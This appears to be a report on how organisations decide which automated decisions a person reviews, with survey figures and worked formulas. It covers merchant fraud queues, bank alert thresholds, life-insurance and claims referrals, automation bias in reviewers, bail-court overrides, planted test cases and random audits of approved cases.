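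In banking, the productive share just above the line corresponds to the gain on the last case reviewed. Small samples give poor estimates. Finding nothing in 100 cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so if 2,000 customers a month fall just below the line, the bank could be missing 60 reports a month. The test also covers only cases near the line. A launderer who keeps his deposits to $9,000 a month is far below it, and only a random audit or a different rule would find him. A case counts as productive if an analyst found it suspicious, even if no crime is proven.

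Supervisors expect a bank to set its alert thresholds according to risk and then hire enough people to review the alerts. In February 2018, US authorities penalised U.S. Bank for failings that included limiting the number of alerts to match its staffing. The bank's own tests of transactions below the alert thresholds had found a significant number that were suspicious, and it responded by stopping the tests. A New York rule that took effect in 2017 requires banks to keep checking that their thresholds are still relevant.

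This conflicts with how the shop fills its day, but the difference is justified. The shop bears most of the loss from an order it leaves unread, so its shadow price is roughly right. Most of the harm from a missed report falls on the victims of the crimes behind the laundered money, so a bank that counted only its own costs would review too little.

### How many online orders merchants review

The longest public record of review rates comes from an annual survey of online merchants. The payment company CyberSource, now part of Visa, ran the survey for many years, and the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, now publishes it. Wholesale Central's *Fighting Payment Fraud* (2009) reports on the tenth survey, and Security Magazine covered the one from autumn 2011. Visa's *CyberSource Brings Real-Time Fraud Analytics to Merchants* quotes the 2015 report, and CyberSource's *Online Fraud Benchmark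 Report* (2017) gives the results from autumn 2016. The Merchant Risk Council's *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2024) is the 25th edition.

| Period | Who answered | Orders reviewed | Reviewed orders accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Merchants that review | 33% | – | Wholesale Central |
| 2008 | Merchants that review | 32% | – | Wholesale Central |
| 2010 | North American merchants that review | 24% | – | Security Magazine |
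| 2011 | Those that review, among 325 North American merchants | 27% | – | Security Magazine |
| 2015 report | North American merchants | 27% | – | Visa |
| Autumn 2016 | Those that review, among 466 US and Canadian businesses | 25% | 89% | CyberSource |
| 2024 report | Merchants worldwide | 25% | – | Merchant Risk Council |
| 2025 report | Merchants worldwide | 23% | 81% | Merchant Risk Council |
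| Late 2025 | 564 of the 1,278 merchants surveyed in 37 countries | 21% | 82% | Merchant Risk Council |

Security Magazine's wording suggests that the 24% and 27% are shares of merchants, but these figures make sense only as shares of orders. For the gap after 2016, Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Global Fraud and Payments Survey Report 2022* (2022) mentions slight decreases in the share of orders reviewed.

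Much of the fall in the reported rate, from a third to a fifth in 18 years, may come from a change in which merchants are counted. The figures up to 2011 and the one for 2016 cover only merchants that review any orders, which were 75% of merchants in 2011 and 79% in 2016. If the others reviewed nothing, the average across all merchants was about 20% in both years. The recent figures seem to include every merchant that answered, so the latest 21% may represent no fall since 2011. The question has also changed. CyberSource reported the share of orders "sent to manual review", while the current survey asks what share of orders a merchant screens for fraud, by software and by hand.

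The relationship between review rate and merchant size has also changed. In 2008, merchants with under $500,000 in yearly online sales reviewed 51% of their orders. The survey suggested that their low volume made this possible, according to Wholesale Central. In 2016, the rate ranged from 47% at businesses with sales below $5 million to 8% at those above $100 million. Fixed capacity would produce this pattern, since orders grow faster than the fraud team. In the latest survey, the rate was 21% at the smallest merchants and 20% at the largest. The Merchant Risk Council's own members, most of them large companies, reported 8%, though only 52 of them answered. A change this big suggests that the newer survey reaches different merchants or that they understand the question differently.

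All these figures are averages of merchants' own estimates, with every merchant weighted equally regardless of size. In the years when large merchants reviewed a much smaller share of their orders than small ones did, the share of all online orders that a person reviewed was well below the published average.

CyberSource, which sells automated screening, took the 89% acceptance rate in 2016 as a sign that merchants were reviewing more orders than they needed to. The inference is weak, because a high acceptance rate is normal when approving a fraud costs five times as much as refusing a good customer. In the example shop on a normal day, about 14% of the reviewed orders are fraudulent and analysts accept 84% of the orders they review, but each review is still worth more than it costs.

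Reviewers still seem to make most of the decisions to refuse an order. In the latest survey, merchants reviewed 21% of orders and declined 18% of those, or nearly 4% of all orders, compared with a total refusal rate of 5.2%. The 4% figure is rough because it comes from multiplying averages.

The drop from 25% to 21% since the 2024 report is easier to interpret, because the survey has changed less. The latest survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America, but every region's average was between 20% and 26%, so the new mix explains about one percentage point at most. Pressure to cut costs may explain more. The share of merchants whose top priority in fraud management is minimising costs rose from 10% to 29% over the same period, and 52% expect their spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years.

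## Exceptions defined by rules and amounts: insurance referrals and pended claims

Insurers often define exceptions with fixed rules instead of a score. Their software checks each application or claim against the rules, and a case that breaks one usually goes to a person. A rule can be a limit on age or money, a question with a disqualifying answer, or a check that two records agree.

### Applying for life insurance

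Traditionally, a US applicant for a sizeable life policy gives blood and urine samples and has a short medical exam. An underwriter, the employee who judges the risk, then reads the results. Accelerated underwriting lets applicants who meet certain conditions skip the samples and the exam. *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Goehrke, 2023) dates the first programmes to 2012. An underwriter still reads the files of many applicants who skip the exam.

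Suppose a 42-year-old applies for $750,000 of cover. The software first checks the product, the applicant's age and the sum insured. Klein and Li (2023), in *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, surveyed 24 US insurers for the Society of Actuaries and found that the most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and $100,000 to $1 million. Some insurers vary the maximum sum by age. One accepts up to $3 million at ages 18 to 50 but only $1 million at 51 to 60.

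The health questions come next. A "knock-out" answer, such as a recent heart attack, ends the quick route. Otherwise, the software checks outside records, usually the applicant's prescriptions, driving record and file at MIB, an exchange through which insurers share information from earlier applications. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), 69% of insurers ordered most of their evidence only after checking age and amount, which avoids paying for records on people who could never qualify.

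An applicant with clean records may get an offer immediately, but most applicants do not. The *Individual Life Accelerated Underwriting Survey* (2024) from Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), found that software alone handled 17% of eligible applications. It approved about five in six of those and declined 9%. Underwriters reviewed the rest. They approved 43% of the files they saw without asking for anything more, declined 8%, sent 39% back for the full exam and requested further records, such as a doctor's report, for 10%. The 43% are the obvious candidates for automation, although some presumably needed a judgment that nobody had written down as a rule.

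### How many applications skip the underwriter

Published rates differ partly because some surveys report a share of eligible applications and others a share of all applications. The table gives both rates for three surveys. Figures marked "about" are rough because they come from multiplying or dividing averages.

| Survey | Eligible applications, share of all | No underwriter, share of eligible | No underwriter, share of all |
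|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Li, 2021 applications | 58% | 18% | about 10% |
| Gen Re, 2024 survey | 57% | 17% | about 10% |
| Gen Re, 2025 survey | 59% | about 20% | 12% |

Each survey covered a different mix of insurers, which could easily explain a rise from 10% to 12%. Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* gave a similar figure, 11%, for 27 insurers. However, InsuranceNewsNet's *Munich Re Life US and Paperless Solutions Group announce risk assessment solution*, a marketing release, quotes an industry straight-through rate of 21% from Munich Re's survey two years earlier. The rate probably didn't halve in two years. Seeman and Goehrke, who reported on that earlier survey, write that the industry has no standard definition of straight-through processing.

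The surveys in the table also leave out simplified-issue and guaranteed-issue policies, which involve few health questions and an automatic decision. One insurer told Klein and Li that much of its eligible business was moving to its simplified-issue product. The share of all new US life policies that no underwriter sees is therefore probably higher than 12%, and it can rise without changing the survey results.

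In Gen Re's surveys, the share of applicants eligible for accelerated underwriting rose from 42% in 2021 to 59% in 2025. Yet Munich Re found that the share of applications insurers actually accelerate has changed little since 2020, even after adjusting for the changing mix of companies. It suggests three reasons: larger policies face stricter conditions, new data sources reveal illnesses that the older checks missed, and some insurers deliberately hold the rate down because applicants misstate their health when nobody tests them.

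Under a list of rules, new data tends to send more cases to review, because every extra record is another place where something can look wrong. In the online shop, by contrast, a better model left fewer orders in the review band. Extra data can reduce referrals under rules too, since a clean record can reassure an insurer. Seeman and Goehrke found that programmes with higher acceleration rates tended to use more data sources.

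The 27 insurers Munich Re surveyed predicted that, on average, 49% of their life business would need no underwriter by 2030. Reaching that level would require much faster change than any of these surveys has recorded. Some of the more optimistic insurers pointed to a shrinking supply of underwriters, which would reduce human review whether or not the software improved.

British rates are already far higher. On the UnderwriteMe sales platform, software decided 85% of life applications and 80% of critical-illness applications in 2024, according to the platform's own data, published in FF News. British insurers have generally relied more on the applicant's answers and less on routine exams, so fewer cases need human review from the start.

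### One claim and the people who clear it

Claims software works in much the same way, and US public health programmes publish many of its rules, which they call edits. An edit checks for missing, invalid or conflicting data and attaches a code to the claim for each problem it finds. In North Dakota, the codes determine whether the system marks the claim for payment, denial or suspension, according to ND MMIS's *What Is Suspense Release?* (2014). Public programmes use "suspended" to mean pended.

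Suppose a nursing home bills $9,000 for a resident's care in June. The rules below come from several programmes, but a single claim could trigger all of them.

According to MassHealth's *Suspense Edits for Long Term Care Claims* (2010), when a nursing home in Massachusetts bills for a resident whose member number is not on file, the software keeps rechecking the claim for 14 days and denies it if the number is still missing. The nursing home can correct the number, or the enrolment office can add the resident, but no claims examiner needs to look at the bill. A count of pended claims therefore overstates the amount of human review.

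The nursing home has also already billed for the same dates. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, gives each claim one code for the check that stopped it and another for the desk that holds it. Noridian's *Claim Status Locations* (2025) lists duplicates, entitlement and medical policy among the checks, and medical review and program integrity among the desks. An ordinary claims examiner can usually settle a duplicate by comparing the bills.

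Instructions from the New York State Department of Health (2026) cover claims that another insurer may have to pay first. The provider sends in that insurer's statement, and the department's staff decide the claim. If the statement does not arrive within 60 days, the software denies the claim.

Under DVHA's *Resolve Suspended Claims* (2023), Vermont's contractor sends claims that fit no existing rule to the state. The reimbursement unit handles missing prices, the coordination-of-benefits team handles hospice claims, and other questions go to the appropriate staff, such as the clinical unit. If a claim is more than 30 days old and the state hasn't answered, the contractor adds it to a follow-up list and can raise it at a meeting of managers from both sides.

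The last obstacle is the amount. Property insurance is the clearest example because its limits apply to employees as well as software. According to Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog for policyholders, a new adjuster's settlement limit is a few thousand dollars and an experienced one's is $20,000 to $50,000. A larger settlement almost always needs approval from a supervisor, a claims manager or a committee.

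Health insurers have greatly reduced these referrals. Software decided 37% of US health claims in 2002, 75% in 2009 and 79% in 2011, according to industry figures in Managed Healthcare Executive. Providers sent more claims electronically between 2009 and 2011, which probably helped, since software can reject an incomplete form before anyone submits it.

At UnitedHealth the rate had reached about 90% by May 2025. *UnitedHealth CTO says AI investments can help a health care system* (Kell, 2025) reports the technology chief's statement that most of the other 10% had clerical problems, such as missing details, and that staff approved 98% of them. Unlike fraud analysts, who mainly look for bad orders, these reviewers mostly complete paperwork. The company planned to have AI fill in some of the missing information, which would reduce referrals without requiring the software to make harder judgments.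 *UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the head of the company's insurance business had told investors that software now handled "very complex claims" that the company had never expected to automate.

### How rules pile up

A rule is easy to explain. Michigan's health department told providers to look up the codes on a suspended claim to find out why it had stopped (MDHHS, *August 7 2026 Suspended Claims*, 2026). A provider who learned only that the claim had scored 0.27 would not know what to correct. Among the life insurers in Klein and Li's survey, 83% recorded why an applicant had failed to qualify for accelerated underwriting, and half of those told the applicant or the agent. Rules are also easy to audit, because an auditor can check by hand whether the software applied the rule correctly to a single claim.

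But Michigan posted that notice because it had an unusually high number of suspended claims, and it could only ask providers for more time. Pass-or-fail rules don't rank cases, so managers can't drop the least valuable reviews, as the online shop did. They have to switch off a whole rule or let the queue grow.

Each new rule also looks harmless. Suppose an insurer has 50 independent rules and each stops 1% of claims. Together they stop 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, of claims. Removing one rule reduces this by only 0.6 percentage points, because the other rules still stop many of the same claims. An employee who proposes removing it would save colleagues little work and might be blamed for the next bad payment.

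New Jersey's list of edits for Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, shows how rules accumulate. NJMMIS's *Encounter Edit Code Descriptions* (2026) still includes a 2013 exception that lets records of claims denied by a health plan bypass edits 023 and 024 and get edit 144 instead. Life insurers seem to maintain their rules better. In Gen Re's 2024 survey, 64% reviewed them on a fixed schedule and 25% only "as needed", although insurers may review a rule without removing it.

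Medicare recently removed some of its referrals to human review. When another insurer pays first, it attaches codes explaining why it did not pay the whole bill, and Medicare's software uses them to pay, deny or suspend the claim. *Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs) Part B, the Multi-Carrier System (MCS)* (CMS, 2026) revises the treatment of 46 codes from July 2026, after discussions between the agency and its contractors. Thirty of them now lead to denial, eight let the claim proceed and eight send it to a person.

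The agency lists the previous treatment of 32 codes. Of these, 24 used to send a claim to manual review and no longer do, while seven that the software used to process now require a person. Eighteen of the 24 became automatic denials. The agency and its contractors made these changes by agreeing in advance on what the answer should be, which did not require a more accurate model. The contractors' earlier practice varied widely. When the code meant that a provider was not eligible to perform the service, three contractors paid the claim and three denied it, so a single rule at least treats those providers alike.

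### What a monetary limit approximates

Limits on amounts are the rules closest to a cost-based threshold. In the fraud example, a perfect review was worth making when the probability of fraud times the loss exceeded the cost of the review. For a claim, the loss from a wrong payment is roughly the amount claimed. An insurer with no score can use the average error rate for that type of claim and review everything above

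limit = cost of a review / average error rate.

According to industry figures in Managed Healthcare Executive, an automatic decision costs $0.99 and a delayed claim, which often needs manual work, costs $3.99. Review therefore adds about $3 per claim. If 1% of claims of a given type are entirely wrong and reviewers catch them all, review saves more than it costs for claims above $300. If only 0.1% are wrong, the threshold for review should be $3,000.

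An adjuster's authority stops at a certain sum for the same reason. Suppose one settlement in 20 is too high by 10%, so overpayment averages 0.5% of the amount. If a supervisor's check costs $100 and catches half of the overpayment, it saves an average of 0.25% of the settlement, which exceeds the cost of the check only for settlements above $40,000. More careful adjusters should have higher limits because they leave less overpayment for the supervisor to find.

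Age bands in life insurance follow the same logic. A limit of $3 million up to age 50 and $1 million from 51 to 60 would be right if skipping the exam cost the insurer three times as much per dollar of cover in the older group.

The approximation fails when the error rate varies within a type of claim. With a limit of $300, the insurer would pay a $250 claim unread even if it had a 5% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of $12.50. It would also spend $3 reviewing a $2,000 claim with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, where the expected loss is only $2. Multiplying a calibrated score by the amount would get both right. Large cases may also be safer than small ones. Pickett and Kachelmuss report in *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis* that the estimated extra mortality from skipping the exam is lower on policies of $500,000 and above, perhaps because insurers check those applicants more strictly.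 Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends* notes that Canadian insurers still concentrate their random holdouts, a form of random audit, on policies above that amount.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter as prices rise. If claim costs rise by 5% a year, a claim that would cost $5,000 today will reach a $10,000 limit in about 14 years, and the insurer will then be reviewing claims it once considered too small to check.

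Life insurers have raised their limits much faster than inflation. The average maximum for accelerated underwriting rose from $800,000 in the Society of Actuaries' 2019 survey to $2.1 million in the 2022 one. One insurer told Klein and Li that it went from $1 million to $2 million after "a lot of back testing". But of the 17 insurers that changed their limits on amounts between 2020 and 2022, eight did so because of the pandemic, when exams were hard to arrange. Insurers at first described many of the increases as temporary but then left them in place, and competitors raised their own limits to keep up.

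## How well people decide the cases sent to them

Sending a case to a reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer decides it better than the software would have. That depends on what the reviewer can find out that the software lacks, and on some habits that make people poor at checking software.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced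 radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

An error rate of 30% is normal in a review band, though it would be alarming in software that reads every mammogram. An on-screen recommendation to approve an order that scores 0.27 is wrong 27% of the time.

Training people to use AI does not seem to stop them from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could choose to consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could choose to consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. The trial measured the harm from bad advice, but it had no group without AI, so it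 cannot show whether doctors did better with the advice than they would have without it.

A recommendation can also change decisions without adding information. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that decisions changed even when the algorithm's risk predictions did not.

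This looks like anchoring, in which the first number or suggestion people see pulls their judgment towards it. Albright argues that judges follow recommendations because doing so exposes them to less blame if the decision turns out badly. The EDPS likewise warns that reviewers may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. If fear of blame is the cause, a manager has to change how the company treats honest mistakes as well as what the screen displays.

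### Rare cases, time pressure and lost practice

People who search for something rare often miss it, even when no software is involved. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases radiologists saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, but radiologists would presumably take more care with apparently real patients than in an obvious test.

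In the example shop, 14% of the orders in the queue are fraudulent on a normal day, so fraud is much more common there than cancer is in screening. But if the shop reduces its lower threshold, it adds many honest orders to the queue, and analysts may start to miss frauds they used to catch. The threshold formulas treat each order separately and leave out this effect, which could be large. If the share of frauds that analysts miss rose from 12% to 30%, the upper threshold would fall from 0.55 to 0.35.

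Time quotas probably make matters worse. An analyst who must clear 50 orders in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each, and the quickest way to finish one is to find nothing wrong. People already tend to stop searching early when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. The students took an average of 2.76 seconds to report correctly that there was no T when Ts were rare, and 2.99 seconds when the researchers mixed in extra trials with more Ts. The students had no quota, so the experiment shows only the tendency that a quota would reinforce.

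Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. An analyst who sees only the doubtful 5% of orders gradually forgets what an ordinary order looks like. The problem is worse if she never learns how her cases turned out, which is common with refused orders.

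### Overrides in a bail court

Courts offer unusually good field evidence because judges are free to ignore the software and cases are often assigned to them almost at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

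A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, the comparison would be between those defendants and the 80% the algorithm ranked safest.

Judges had detained some of those defendants, which raises the selective labels problem again. To get around it, the researchers took all defendants below a given risk score and measured how defendant misconduct varied with the share each judge released. They extended that trend to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. This works because each judge received a similar mix of cases.

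At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (15%) more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The difference in success seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses,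 and they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants right after hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the individual estimates were too imprecise to show reliably who the best judges were, so they could not be used to let only the best 10% override the software. A fraud team that wanted to rank its analysts this way would face the same difficulty.

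### When adding a person helps

The judges decided every case, whereas a review band is supposed to pick out the cases where a person is most useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give some support to this idea. They pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options.

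The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the better one. When the AI was better, adding a person lost 0.54. One set of experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
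| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A review band selects cases in which the software has low confidence, which makes a person more likely to do better than the software. But these cases may be hard for people too. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, as a review band does, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

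Most of the participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its output and people got this feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although this estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. No study directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Still, a shop can easily tell its analysts which of the orders they approved later led to disputes.

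Studies with language models give mixed results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

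Reviewers in other studies did much better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the requirements for winning an uncontested debt case. With the assistant, which supplied citations, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%, and they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually spotted the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model's help. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, found no evidence that bankers with the final say made an AI's investment advice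 worse.

One possible reason for the difference is that reviewers in the debt cases could check a specific claim against a document, while doctors reading a fluent draft message had to notice for themselves what was wrong or missing. A fraud analyst who can phone the customer is more like the debt reviewers.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most research finds that people follow bad advice and override good advice. Requiring human oversight therefore reassures the public without making the system much safer, and it lets agencies adopt algorithms that nobody would accept without oversight. It also shifts blame from the algorithm to the people who use it.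 For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed.

Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when people frequently override it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. If the algorithm ignores an important factor, the agency should add that factor. Before using any algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency should publish a justification, including evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval.

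The EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair.

The main reply is that some reviewers know things that no agency could have put into the algorithm. American Express could not have programmed its system for every family emergency, but an authorizer could listen to a customer's explanation over the phone. The best bail judges seem to have added value in this way, and Green cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. These cases weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency that expects its staff to perform like the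 best 10% of judges should have to show that they do.

### Remedies for inattentive review

Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion should reduce anchoring. Albright's results suggest that this would change decisions, but not that it would improve them. Hiding the score permanently would probably make decisions worse, since people in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments did much better with AI than without it. A company could also have the reviewer and the system judge each case separately, then combine their judgments with a formula. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases, combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of people or AI alone, because people and AI make different errors.

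Minimum review times are easy to impose, but forced delays have done little to help people detect rare targets. Becker and colleagues report that missed targets remained a problem when people had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was to add bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

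Planting known cases has a similar effect. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary trials helped students find more of the real ones, without a significant rise in false alarms. When the students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. So a fraud team that plants only stolen-card orders should not expect its analysts to get better at spotting hijacked accounts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners per image achieved, though a second screener is expensive.

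Managers can also track how often reviewers override the software. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But pressure can change how often reviewers override the software without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A target for overrides could have the opposite effect, leading reviewers to reject good recommendations to meet it.

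### What a low override rate means

If reviewers override only 2% of recommendations, the software may be nearly always right or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. The override rate depends on three things: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch (*s*) and the share of correct ones that they mistakenly override (*a*):

override rate = *es* + (1 − *e*)*a*.

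Planted cases can separate the two explanations because they measure *s* and *a* directly. The manager adds old cases with known answers to the normal queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a correct one, and counts the overrides. Rearranging the formula then gives the software's error rate:

*e* = (override rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

Suppose reviewers override 0.5% of the correct planted recommendations. If they catch 90% of the wrong ones, an override rate of 2% means that the software is wrong 1.7% of the time, and about 17 errors in every 10,000 recommendations get past the reviewers. If they catch only 20%, the same override rate means that the software is wrong 7.7% of the time, and about 615 errors in every 10,000 get past them. If they override wrong recommendations no more often than correct ones, the override rate can't show how accurate the software is.

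The mammogram study is a good model for such a test. Evans and colleagues gave the planted cases fictitious names, kept them out of the official records and told radiologists that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case beforehand. A shop would have to stop staff from shipping a planted order or phoning its supposed customer.

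The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real ones. Past orders that the software recommended approving and that later led to fraud disputes are a good source. Legitimate orders that it recommended refusing are harder to find, again because of selective labels. The test is also slow. If five analysts review 250 orders a day between them, with one planted error per 100 orders, the shop would need 40 working days to collect 100 results. Those results would be enough to tell a catch rate of 20% from one of 90%, but too few to compare the five analysts with each other.

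## Random audits of automatically approved cases

Planted cases show how well reviewers judge the orders they see. Reviewers in the example shop see only 5% of orders, so the shop needs random audits to find out how often the software is wrong about the other 95%.

### What a firm can't learn from its review band

With selective labels, the outcomes that earlier decisions ruled out can't be observed, but bail researchers can partly get around this because some judges are more lenient than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, removes those the model considers riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares misconduct among the rest with the stricter judge's record. This doesn't help the shop much, because its software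 applies the same thresholds to every order, leaving no more lenient decision-maker for comparison.

Disputes over the shop's 9,300 approved orders can take weeks to arrive. Its records don't show how many of the 200 customers it refused were honest, so the number could be anywhere from none to all of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the general case, in which the earlier decision-maker may have had information missing from the data. The data then give only a range for some measures of error, and getting a single figure requires stronger assumptions.

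Reviewing more of the band doesn't fill the gap, since reviewers can learn little about orders that score 0.02 from those that score 0.27. Lenders have long tried to fill a similar gap by guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) checked such guesses against loans from a randomised trial and found only modest potential to improve credit scores.

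### How many audits are enough

Suppose the shop audits *n* randomly chosen approved orders and finds no fraud. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, that chance first drops below 5% at *n* = 149. So after 149 clean audits the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its approved orders are fraudulent. The general formula is

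*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up,

or roughly 3/*p*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean audits. At $4 each, the first test costs $596 and the second $11,980.

The number of audits needed hardly depends on how many orders the shop receives, so auditing costs a large firm much less per order. The figure of 149 assumes that the audits find no errors. Software with a true error rate of 1% meets the 2% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 audits without an error. If the shop wants to allow for one error, it needs 236 audits.

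Auditors can also miss frauds. If they miss 20% of them, 149 clean audits show only that the error rate is below 2.5%. Random audits are also slow to detect a new kind of attack. If thieves use a new trick in 0.1% of approved orders, a monthly audit of 200 orders has an 18% chance of including even one of those orders.

### Whether old audits justify automation today

Fraud changes over time, so past audits may not describe current payments. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks what a manager can still conclude from them. The software can approve, block or refer a payment, as in the example shop. The manager sets a limit for each kind of error, such as at most 2% fraud among approved payments and at most 5% honest customers' payments among blocked ones. Analysts still review every payment for which the evidence doesn't yet support automation.

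Deng first proves that past audits alone can't guarantee anything about the current error rate. The proof compares two worlds with identical records up to this morning, including scores, audits and all known outcomes. Every payment the software approves today is honest in one world and fraudulent in the other. The manager sees the same records in both and so makes the same decision, but the error rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second, so no limit below 100% holds in both.

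The proof is simple, and philosophers have long made the same point about learning from experience. Its practical consequence is that the manager has to assume something about how fast the error rate could be rising. Deng's method requires that figure in advance, multiplies it by the average age of the audit evidence and subtracts the result from the limit. If α is the limit, ρ the allowance for change and δ the accepted risk of authorising automation wrongly, the smallest number of clean audits is

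*n* = ln δ / ln(1 − (α − ρ)), rounded up.

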